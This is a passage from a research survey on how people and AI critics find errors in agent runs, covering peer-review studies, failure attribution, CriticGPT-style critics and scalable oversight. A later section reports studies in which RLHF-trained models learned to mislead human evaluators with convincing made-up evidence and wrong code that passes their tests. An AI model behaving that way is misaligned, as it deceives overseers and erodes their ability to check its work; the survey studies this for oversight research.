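Journals have relied on expert reviewers for much longer than AI developers have, and studies of peer review are much larger. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) studied 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers, then sent all three to every reviewer over the course of the study. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 reviewers took part for each paper.

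On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some reviewers received training between papers, either face to face or from a self-taught package, but the training had only a small effect.

Reviewers most often reported biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Reviewers who didn't recommend rejection also found fewer errors overall. However, a reviewer can still reach the right verdict on a paper while missing most of its errors.

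Treating silence as approval helped in the Pac-Man experiments, but with these reviewers it would lead a learner to accept about six of the nine major errors. Some reviewers may have noticed errors without reporting them, which would mislead the learner just the same.

Reviewers also have trouble noticing omissions. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. Such a deficiency can be an omission, such as not explaining how the researchers assigned patients to treatments. An omission adds no false statement to the paper, so to notice it a reviewer has to know what the paper should have included.

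A checklist can supply that knowledge. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, trained junior researchers who used an online checklist detected inadequate reporting more accurately than journals' usual review process did. Reminding people that a checklist exists seems to do much less. Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research, reviewed ten studies and found that reminder emails probably have little or no effect on how complete papers are, and that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. The specification in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies is also a kind of checklist, but its answers are already filled in. The junior researchers had to answer the questions themselves, which may be why their checklist worked better.

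People also have difficulty spotting contradictions between distant passages. Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, asked 260 readers to look for statements that could not both be true. Each statement may look fine on its own, so a reader has to remember one while reading the other. A reviewer of an agent's run faces the same problem when step 7 conflicts with a request they read six steps earlier.

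### Finding the decisive mistake in a long run

A reviewer who knows that a run failed still has to find the cause. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, had three experts do this for 184 failed runs in which several language-model agents worked together. To decide what counts as the cause, the researchers imagined correcting one step. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Step t is *decisive* if

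Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

where everything before t stays the same and the agents act correctly afterwards. Several steps can meet this condition. When the booking agent is about to pay, for example, going back to change the date would still save the trip. The experts therefore had to name the earliest decisive step, which is step 7.

The experts spent 84 hours on the task, or about 27 minutes per run. To check whether a web-browsing agent had overlooked something, for instance, an expert might have to visit every page the agent had seen. The experts were unsure about 15–30% of their own answers, and disagreed about some of these until they discussed them.

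Reviewing a failed run is difficult partly because it contains many errors that don't matter. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked three people to mark every wrong step in 50 failed runs. They agreed unanimously on 381 errors, nearly eight per run, but only one in each run was decisive. The agent later repaired 62% of the other 331, and 31% persisted to the end. The remaining 7%, such as a miscount of search results that the agent never used, stayed in the record but affected nothing. A reviewer who stops at the first error she sees will often critique something the agent later fixed.

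People agree less about the decisive step as runs get longer. Qi and colleagues' annotators scored 0.91 out of 1 for agreement on customer-service runs averaging 29 steps, and 0.67 on coding runs averaging 120 steps. The second figure excludes 24 of the original 110 coding runs because all three annotators had chosen different steps. Any two annotators agreed on 67% of the remaining runs. Including the other 24 would lower this to about 52%.

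These annotators also had a lot of help. They knew that each run had failed, could see details such as which tests the code didn't pass, and had suggestions from three AI models. Such help is becoming standard because the records are so long. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), a failed run averaged 73 messages and 65,100 tokens, and the researchers considered reading every run unaided "prohibitively slow", so a model suggested where to look. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), two people checked an AI model's draft labels for each of 1,184 failed coding runs. They agreed closely, with scores of 0.78 to 0.94, but both started from the same draft, so the scores don't show how well they would have agreed without it.

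### Do people mark the cause or the symptom?

Agreement doesn't prove that people have found the real cause, since they could all be marking the place where the failure becomes obvious. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested this by restarting a coding agent from different points in its own failed runs. Let V(t) be the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from the end of step t. The damage done by step t is then

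drop at t = V(t − 1) − V(t)

Suppose the booking agent restarts many times from just before step 7 and books the right flight in 30% of the attempts. If it restarts just after step 7, with the Saturday fare selected, it never fixes the date, so V drops from 0.3 to 0 at that step. When the agent then books the hotel from the Saturday, V is already 0, so the drop is 0.

In an environment without randomness, this drop is the action's advantage with the sign reversed. COACH assumes that a person's mark measures an advantage, so restarting the agent tests that assumption directly.

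One person with a software-engineering background read 30 failed runs and 10 successful ones without knowing which were which. He or she found no mistake in seven of the failed runs and wrongly reported one in a successful run. In the other 23 failed runs, the marked steps compared with the actual drop as follows:

| Position of the marked step | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| Before the largest drop | 3 |
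| Within the stretch where the largest drop occurred | 2 |
| After it, while the agent still had some chance | 8 |
| After the agent's chance had become very low | 10 |

In 18 of 23 runs, the annotator marked a step that came after the largest drop in the agent's chance of success. Shen and colleagues also restarted the agent immediately before and after ten of the marked steps, and for five of them the chance of success didn't drop. One annotator's results can't show how well reviewers in general would do. But this annotator didn't know the outcome or see AI suggestions, which is closer to how someone would review an agent's work in practice.

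A critique can be valid even if it misses the step where the chance of success drops, since a later step can be a mistake even when the run can no longer succeed. But if a reviewer marks only the later mistake, such as the hotel booking instead of the flight, the agent may keep making the earlier one. The drop also depends on the agent, because a serious error may lower that chance only slightly if the agent usually notices and repairs it.

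Some failures have no single cause. Shen and colleagues distinguish *cliffs*, in which one step accounts for at least half of the total drop in the agent's chance of success, from *erosion*, in which the loss is spread out. If the chance falls from 0.6 to 0 in six equal drops, naming any one step explains only a sixth of the failure.

Zhang and colleagues' experts also appear to have marked some errors late. In Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, an AI model searched 88 of the same runs for the earliest error that led to the failure. It chose the experts' step in 40 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. When it chose an earlier step, the agents had usually written a wrong assumption into their plan or list of facts at that step, then acted on it at the step the experts marked. However, the model's task differed slightly from the experts', and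 people checked only the 11 cases in which its answer was later.

The same model labeled 72% of the failed runs it analyzed, including a few from other collections, as containing evidence against the error before the failure. Much of the information a reviewer needs may therefore already be in the record, although the agents themselves rarely used it.

Wang, Wen and colleagues also found a cause of failure that the experts had no way to report. In 26 of the 58 runs from one system, a content filter had crashed the program that coordinated the agents. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The experts had to blame a particular agent, and in 21 of the 25 runs they chose one other than the coordinator. Those agents may also have made real mistakes, but the form had no place to record the crash. Similarly, the translation students who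 could only mark wrong words had no way to report missing ones.

### What is known about each type of error

The types below overlap. Step 7, for example, is both silent and local.

| Type of error | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | People readily identified defects that made the checks fail (Dissanayake and colleagues) | A comment explained each defect, so the result doesn't show how well people diagnose a bare error message |
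| Silent | People fixed 28 of 71, and were confident in most of their misses (Dissanayake and colleagues) | The researchers planted the defects in short functions, and success ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the defect |
| Wrong step | Annotators with AI suggestions mostly agreed on the decisive step (Qi and colleagues). An unaided annotator usually marked a step after the damage (Shen and colleagues) | The unaided result comes from one person |
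| Missing step | Half of the recipe lists were wrong, mostly because the agent hadn't scrolled far enough (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues). Peer reviewers found a fifth of reporting deficiencies (*Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature*) | None of these studies compares missing steps with wrong ones in the same agent runs |
| Local | One misplaced `<=` escaped 11 of 12 people, so a small error in one place can still be hard to find (Dissanayake and colleagues) | The study had no errors spread over many steps for comparison |
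| Spread over many steps | Agreement was lower on long coding runs (Qi and colleagues). Readers had difficulty spotting contradictions in a trial report (Cole and colleagues) | The long runs also involved a different kind of task, so length may not be the only cause |
| Wrong or invented fact | Three of six people noticed that the agent had guessed a price, and none found the right answer (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | Very small numbers. Users seldom complain about invented facts, but nobody has counted how many they overlook |
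| Hidden assumption | Two of 12 people learned that the agent had assumed the family lived out of state, one of them because it asked (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | Listing the assumptions helped some people find errors, but no study has tested the list separately from the rest of the display |

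## Do critiques written by AI help people find errors?

People working without help miss many errors, including most of the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. An AI critic, a model that critiques another model's work, might point out such errors. Checking a reported error is usually easier than finding it. If a critic writes "Step 7 selects a Saturday flight, but the traveller asked for Friday", a reviewer of the Vienna booking only has to compare two lines of the record. But critics also report errors that don't exist, and a reviewer may believe them.

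### Learning from human critiques

The simplest way to train a critic is to train a model to imitate critiques that people have written. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) did this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, for short summaries that answer a question about a text. In one example, an answer about a story's setting describes a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the answer should mention that the kingdom is in a video game.

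To test the critic, the researchers asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. People with the critic found about 50% more flaws. They criticised 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% for people working alone, and rated the summaries 4.9 out of 7 on average instead of 5.6. Most of the additional flaws were minor. The critic mainly pointed out omissions, which reviewers often overlook.

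People edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted, so they might have been accepting whatever the critic wrote. Saunders and colleagues therefore included summaries whose writers had deliberately added a subtle flaw and could check whether reviewers found it. Reviewers found the flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the critic. The writers judged 73% of the unaided reviewers' critiques valid, and 71% of the assisted reviewers', so the additional critiques were about as reliable as the rest.

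Even with help, reviewers missed more than half of the planted flaws. The model's critiques were also less helpful on average than human ones. Saunders and colleagues note that a model trained only to imitate people is unlikely to make a criticism that none of those people would have made.

### What a model detects but doesn't explain

A model may be able to tell that an answer is flawed without being able to explain the flaw. This limits its use as a critic, because a reviewer can check a specific criticism but can only trust or ignore a bare warning. Saunders and colleagues measured the gap between the two abilities as follows:

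1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
2. To measure detection, the model estimates how likely each answer is to contain a flaw, and the researchers keep the answer with the lower estimate.
3. To measure critique, the model criticises both answers. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the researchers keep the answer with the less serious flaw.
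4. People rate the answers that each method kept.

If detection selects better answers than critique does, the model has some information about quality that its critiques don't convey. Suppose the model compares two Vienna bookings and estimates an 80% chance that the Saturday booking is flawed and a 30% chance that the Friday booking is, so detection keeps the Friday one. If the model criticises only the seat in the Saturday booking and the expensive hotel in the Friday one, a person might decide that the hotel is the bigger problem and wrongly keep the Saturday booking.

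On summaries, detection did better than critique. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the gap between detection and critique did not appear to narrow across the five models tested. Detection also did better on a logic puzzle, while critique did better on addition and multiple-choice reading questions.

The measurement has biases in both directions. A person filters out invalid critiques, which gives the critique method an advantage. The detector can use clues that aren't flaws, such as the writing style of someone whose summaries are usually weak. A gap therefore doesn't prove that the model can detect a specific flaw but leaves it out of its critique.

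### Learning from planted bugs

People can also train a critic by grading its critiques, but a grader who hasn't noticed a bug can't penalise the critic for missing it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) solved this by paying contractors to add bugs to code that ChatGPT had written. In one example, a function that should return n separate empty lists instead returns `[[]] * n`, which repeats one list n times, so changing one changes them all.

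The contractor who planted each bug described it as a code reviewer would, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The same contractor then graded several critiques of the altered code. A reward model learned to predict these grades, and its predictions served as the reward for training CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model, with reinforcement learning. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, probably because graders agreed less often when they had no known bug to look for.

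McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more planted bugs than the contractors did. In blind comparisons, graders preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. The contractors made fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the software library involved.

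Planted bugs resemble CriticGPT's training data, so the researchers also tested it on bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself. A person had already caught each of these, which makes them easier than average for people to find. The results were closer:

| Comparison on natural bugs | How often graders preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person | 63% |
| A person using CriticGPT against a person alone | 60% |
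| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 63% |

People using CriticGPT started from its critique and edited it. They covered serious problems about as thoroughly as CriticGPT did alone, and more thoroughly than people working without it. They also reported fewer false or trivial problems than CriticGPT did. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they mainly helped by removing bad criticisms.

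CriticGPT was tested on short pieces of code. An early critic didn't significantly help contractors with harder code, when they had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a programming-competition problem was correct, without running either. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find correct ones, but the critic got only one attempt at each critique and couldn't find the bugs.

McAleese and colleagues also trained separate models to detect whether someone had planted a bug. In the 10% of cases where the largest detector was most confidently wrong, critics still found the bug about 54% of the time, so a separate detector does not reliably predict what a critic can find.

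### False and trivial criticisms

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers that a person had rated flawless, most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, another reviewer read its critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison favours CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem.

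A critic that makes more comments is more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to report false or trivial ones. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off by generating 28 critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + k × number of comments

where k sets how much an additional comment is worth. Suppose one critique makes two comments and scores 1.0, and another makes five and scores 0.7. With k = 0.05, the totals are 1.10 and 0.95, so the system chooses the shorter critique. With k = 0.2, they are 1.4 and 1.7, and it chooses the longer one. The four settings they tried produced two, three, four and five comments on average, and they used four in most experiments. They didn't know which setting would produce the best training data.

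False criticisms can mislead people as well as waste their time. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), people sometimes label an answer wrongly after reading about a problem that doesn't exist.

OpenAI later built a code reviewer for everyday use, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. They wanted it to make only comments whose expected benefit exceeds their cost:

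P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose fixing a serious bug now saves 60 minutes later, checking the comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. The comment is worth making if it has more than a 21% chance of being correct. For a small bug, where fixing it now saves only 10 minutes, the chance has to exceed 75%.

Trębacz and colleagues accepted that the reviewer would miss some bugs, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. They recommend that critics that train code-writing models instead catch as many errors as possible, even if some of their complaints are wrong.

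Better access to information can reduce both missed problems and false alarms. The reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole codebase and run code than when it saw only the proposed change.

The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote entirely by itself. Developers changed the code after 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of the reviewer's comments on human-written changes. These figures show that developers found many of the comments useful, but they don't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed or how many the developers would have found without it.

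### Rewarding critiques that improve the answer

A critic can also learn without anyone grading its critiques. A second model answers a question, reads the critique and revises its answer, and the critic earns a reward if the revision is correct. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that a critic trained with this reward alone doesn't learn to tell right answers from wrong ones.

On mathematics problems, critics that earned a point for every correct revision became too cautious. They seldom caused the other model to spoil a correct answer, but they didn't get much better at helping it fix wrong ones. Changing the reward to 1 point for fixing a wrong answer and only 0.2 for keeping a correct one made the critics too aggressive. They prompted more fixes but still caused the other model to abandon too many correct answers.

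Critique-RL therefore trains the critic in two stages. In the first, it earns a point for correctly judging whether the original answer is right. In the second, its reward is

1 if the revision is correct + 0.2 if the critic's verdict on the original was correct

and a penalty discourages it from drifting too far from what it learned in the first stage.

A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters solved 45.7% of MATH, a set of competition problems, without a critic. It solved 53.9% with a critic trained mainly on the success of revisions, and 58.4% with one trained by Critique-RL. The first critic judged the original answers correctly 71.4% of the time, compared with 85.2% for the Critique-RL critic. Critique-RL produced a much smaller gain on another test, AQuA, where it raised the score from 63.4% to 65.8%.

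This training needs a way to check answers automatically, which is simple for mathematics but not for most agent tasks. Xi and colleagues also tested only whether the critiques helped a model. A critique that prompts a model to fix its answer may not give a person enough information to judge whether the answer was wrong.

### How people review with a critic

A critic can change where people look for errors. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and studied 72 reviews by 29 developers. Developers had no help with a third of the reviews. For another third, they started from a review by ChatGPT (based on GPT-4). For the rest, they started from a review that the researchers had written, which listed every planted problem and was presented as AI-generated.

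| Starting point | Problems reported per review, on average | Planted problems found, median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.7 | 50% |
| ChatGPT's review | 11.8 | 50% |
| A review listing every planted problem | 9.6 | 100% |

ChatGPT's reviews covered 42% of the planted problems on average, and developers who started from them found few others. Most of the additional problems they reported were minor. They also concentrated on the lines ChatGPT had commented on, and together they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for developers without help. Neither kind of AI review saved time, because developers had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

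The last row of the table shows that developers accepted good criticisms, so a better critic than GPT-4 would probably have helped them find more errors. They struggled to find what the critic had missed. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing people the AI's review only after they have written their own. Developers may not like this. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), a field experiment at a Swedish company, found that they generally preferred to have the AI's review first, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

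Reviewers of research papers may be influenced in the same way. In a small trial reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers, who had not seen the critique, rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to show that the critique caused the agreement, but if it did, their average rating would mostly reflect the AI critic's opinion.

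Independent human reviews are valuable partly because people and AI notice different things. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) found that ChatGPT raised 10% of the points that human reviewers had made about the same code, but about 40% of the additional problems it reported were meaningful. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), AI reviewers typically named a weakness and proposed a fix in the same comment, whereas people more often asked questions to understand the code. A reviewer who asks "Why Saturday?" might uncover an error in the Vienna booking even without having seen the traveller's request.

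AI reviewers can also check things that people tend to skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Several praised the AI reviewers for examining the papers' code and finding that it didn't match the text. One scientist thought this was the only way the AI reviews were better than the human ones.

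A critic of agent runs has to notice missing work as well as mistakes. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) examined 154 runs by a coding agent. Of these, 101 were defective, including 76 in which the agent had left out something the task required. All six reviewers were AI models, so the study doesn't show whether a person would have caught more defects with their help.

### What the person still adds

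*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents now review code at least as well as people, and that human approval of agent-written code gives no real assurance. If so, a person who reviews with an AI critic may add little or make the result worse. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

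A person improves on the AI when the two make different mistakes and there is a way to tell which one to trust. Two experiments tested this by accepting the AI's answer when it was confident and using people's answers otherwise. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used 1,918 sentences from AI answers, some accurate and some inaccurate. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. Both experiments measured what people add to an AI that is more accurate than they are overall, but neither tested written critiques of agent runs.

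| Who decided | Fact-checking (Jain and colleagues) | Mixed questions (Xu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| AI | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | 89.3% | 69.3% |

In the fact-checking experiment, the AI's confidence predicted its accuracy well. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect way of choosing between their answers could not have improved on the AI's accuracy by more than that.

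Jain and colleagues then gave people different kinds of help with the sentences the AI was unsure about. When people saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. Showing them only the search results and quotations the AI had found worked better and raised the accuracy of the combined system to 91.3%. But as people became better at the task, the evidence stopped helping, and some of the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate.

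Xu and colleagues also tried showing people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where it had low confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points where the AI's suggestions were correct, but only 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, where the AI was wrong. Like the developers who started from ChatGPT's reviews, people benefited mostly by accepting what the AI got right.

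In another condition, the AI split each question into smaller ones and asked people for help with those it was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but did not improve accuracy at detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suggest that the smaller questions were about what was said in a conversation rather than whether the AI in it was trying to deceive someone.

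## Can critique guide work that no person can fully evaluate?

The experiments with AI critics always had a right answer to compare with, because a contractor had planted the bug or the researchers had already checked the fact. Much of the work that developers want agents to do has no known answer. *Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising AI on work that people can't check directly because it is too hard or there is too much of it.

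Often experts could judge the work but lack the time. A travel agent could find the mistake in the Vienna booking within minutes, but she couldn't review a million bookings a day. Ye and Benton's method suits this situation because an expert's careful assessments of a sample can train a grader for the rest.

For other work, no expert could give a reliable verdict however long she had. For example, an agent might propose an economic policy whose effects will take decades to appear. A grader can't learn from assessments that experts can't make. Critique might still help, because a person may be able to confirm a specific flaw in work that she couldn't judge as a whole.

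### Why a flaw can be easier to check than to find

Suppose an agent states that 8,051 is a prime number. Someone checking this might need 23 divisions to find a factor. If a critic replies "83 × 97", one multiplication shows that the agent is wrong. With larger numbers, finding the factors soon becomes a huge computation, while multiplying them stays easy.

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, makes the idea precise. A problem belongs to the class P if a computer can solve it in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It belongs to NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, deciding whether a number has a factor besides 1 and itself is in NP, and 83 is a certificate for 8,051.

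Saunders and colleagues apply this to training by treating a person as a computer limited to polynomial time and a model as one without limits. What people can supervise then depends on what they have to do:

| What people do | What they can supervise |
|---|---|
| Demonstrate the task | Problems they can solve themselves (P) |
| Judge answers | Problems whose answers they can check (NP and its mirror image, co-NP) |
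| Judge critiques of answers | Problems where a good answer is one with no valid critique |
| Judge critiques of critiques | Problems where a critique counts only if nobody can refute it |

The third row has the logical form "there is an answer such that, for every critique, a person rejects the critique". Each further row adds another "there is" or "for every", and theorists call the resulting series of problem classes the polynomial hierarchy. Saunders and colleagues put training on corrections that people write themselves at the same level in this hierarchy as training on demonstrations, because a person still has to produce the better answer.

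Checking a certificate can involve human judgement as well as arithmetic. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) considers problems where the answer is "yes" exactly when a proof exists that a procedure can verify in a limited number of steps. The procedure may ask for a human judgement at any step. For example, it could ask whether a hotel is within walking distance for someone with a heavy suitcase.

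Saunders and colleagues give an example in which critique could even reveal a common type of security hole that nobody knows about. People who label programs as safe or unsafe would mark programs with this hole as safe, so a model trained on their labels wouldn't learn to avoid it. A critic that found the hole could describe it, and a programmer could then confirm it.

### Flaws without a short demonstration

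The argument works only for flaws that someone can demonstrate briefly. Saunders and colleagues point out that most people can tell a cat from a dog at a glance but would struggle to prove that a particular photo doesn't show a dog. A forecast can likewise be overconfident even if a critic couldn't refute any sentence in it. Saunders and colleagues also found that models can sometimes detect a poor summary without explaining what is wrong with it.

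Breaking a question into smaller ones doesn't always help, because the smaller questions may be no easier than the original. Saunders and colleagues observe that a question about how to solve climate change may lead to complex economic questions, which may in turn depend on predictions about the effects of climate change.

Someone can build a long argument for a false conclusion in which even a capable critic can't find the faulty step. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem, and the prover-estimator method is an attempt to deal with it. People may also wrongly reject good work, because a misleading critique of it may look just like a valid critique of poor work.

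Saunders and colleagues tried a simple version of judging answers by their critiques. They took pairs of summaries, one honest and one deliberately misleading, and had a model write several critiques of each. They counted a summary as worse if the model rated its best critique as more helpful than the other summary's best critique. Generating more critiques made this method better at picking the honest summary, but its accuracy seemed to level off below that of asking the model how likely each summary was to contain a flaw.

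### What it means when the critic finds nothing

Now suppose the agent correctly says that 8,053 is prime. The critic offers no factors, because there are none. But a poor critic would also have offered none for 8,051, which is not prime. How strongly a lack of criticism suggests that the work is correct therefore depends on how often the critic finds flaws that exist.

Let b be the share of outputs that are flawed, d the share of flawed outputs to which the critic objects, and f the share of sound outputs to which it wrongly objects. By Bayes' rule,

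P(flawed, given no objection) = b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

Suppose 30 of 100 outputs are flawed. A critic that catches 40% of flaws objects to 12 of these and misses 18. If it also wrongly objects to 5% of the 70 sound outputs, it passes 66.5 of them on average. Of the 84.5 outputs it passes in total, 18 are flawed, so the critic's approval lowers the chance of a flaw only from 30% to 21%. An objection is much more informative, since it raises that chance to 77%.

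| Critic | Flawed outputs it misses | Sound outputs it passes | Flawed share of outputs with no objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 40% of flaws | 18 of 30 | 66.5 of 70 | 21% |
| Catches 90% of flaws | 3 of 30 | 66.5 of 70 | 4% |
| Five independent critics that each catch 40% | 2.3 of 30 | 54.2 of 70 | 4% |

Five weak critics can match one strong critic if they miss different flaws, but together they wrongly object to 23% of the sound work instead of 5%. Five copies of one model may well miss the same flaws, in which case the share of flaws caught stays close to 21%.

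A developer can estimate these rates when experts are able to judge the work but don't have time to check all of it. If experts carefully check 200 random outputs that the critic didn't object to, they should find about 42 flawed ones with the weaker critic and about nine with the stronger. This check isn't possible when no expert can judge the work. Planting flaws doesn't fully replace it, because people can plant only the kinds of flaws they understand, and the critic may not catch other kinds as well.

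### Training selects for errors that nobody notices

The rates can also change once a developer uses the critic to train the agent. Suppose the agent earns a reward whenever the weaker critic raises no objection. It will stop producing the 12 flawed outputs that the critic catches. It might learn to do that work properly, which would leave 18 flawed outputs in every 100, or to make the same errors in a form the critic misses, which would leave all 30. Objections fall from 15.5 per 100 outputs to about four in either case, so the developer sees almost the same improvement.

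Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training on human approval has the second effect on people. They used reinforcement learning to train small language models on two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. A reward model, trained either on people's judgements of such arguments or on general preference labels, provided the reward. In the second, a model wrote programs and was rewarded for those that passed the two simplest tests, because the researchers had seen that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

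People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the story questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the story. For the programs, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run the code. Approval rose in all three settings, but the share of correct outputs barely did. The researchers also measured how often people approved outputs that were wrong, using questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

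| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general preference labels | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People were as careful as before. They used the full three minutes on the stories both times, spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model, and wrote slightly more tests. The trained models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their made-up evidence was more convincing. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the evaluators wrote. When Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained with true correctness as the reward instead, the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often.

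However, the training had serious problems. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the story questions never saw the story. The model that answered the questions saw only the beginning, which in 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to choose the right answer. Because neither could learn which answers were right, they could learn little except what sounded right. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

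Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings, the story questions with general preference labels. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen in their rerun of the original setup.

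They didn't repeat the human evaluations, so nobody has shown that people would spot the corrected model's mistakes more easily. They also didn't re-examine the other two settings, and they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The 2024 results show that such training can make wrong answers harder for people to reject, but they probably overstate the effect when the model has a fair chance of being right. The model may not have that chance on work that no expert can judge, where the reward also can't depend on correctness.

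### Critiques of critiques

If a critique is easier to judge than the work it criticises, a critique of that critique might be easier still. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, which they revised in January 2026, tested this with 32 university graduates and multiple-choice exam questions. The process has up to four stages:

1. Two people answer the question and write down their reasoning.
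2. A critic reads both answers, assesses them and gives a final answer.
3. At the second level, another person reads the answers and two such critiques, and gives a final answer.
4. At the third level, another person does the same with two second-level critiques as well.

Each "critique" thus ends in a choice among the options, and its accuracy is the share of right choices.

Later stages use more work. A critique requires three judgements, counting the two answers it draws on, a second-level critique requires five and a third-level critique seven. A fair comparison is with a majority vote that takes the same total effort. Five people could each answer the question and vote, for example, instead of contributing to one second-level critique. The results for people judging other people's work were as follows:

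| Exam | One answer | One critique | Vote among answers, equal effort | Vote among critiques, equal effort | One second-level critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 81.8% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 79.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 78.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 83.6% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

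A second-level critique was much more accurate than a single answer, but most of that gain came from involving more people. Compared with the better of the two votes, the second-level critique gained 4.0 percentage points in mathematics, 1.6 on figure puzzles, 1.0 on the civil service exam, 0.2 in English and nothing in Chinese. Each exam had only 64 questions, so one question is worth 1.6 points, and only the mathematics gain was larger than that.

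The researchers tried a third level on two of the exams. It scored 67.2% in English, compared with 63.3% for the best vote of equal effort, and 93.8% in mathematics, compared with 91.2%. These gains are somewhat larger but still amount to only two or three questions.

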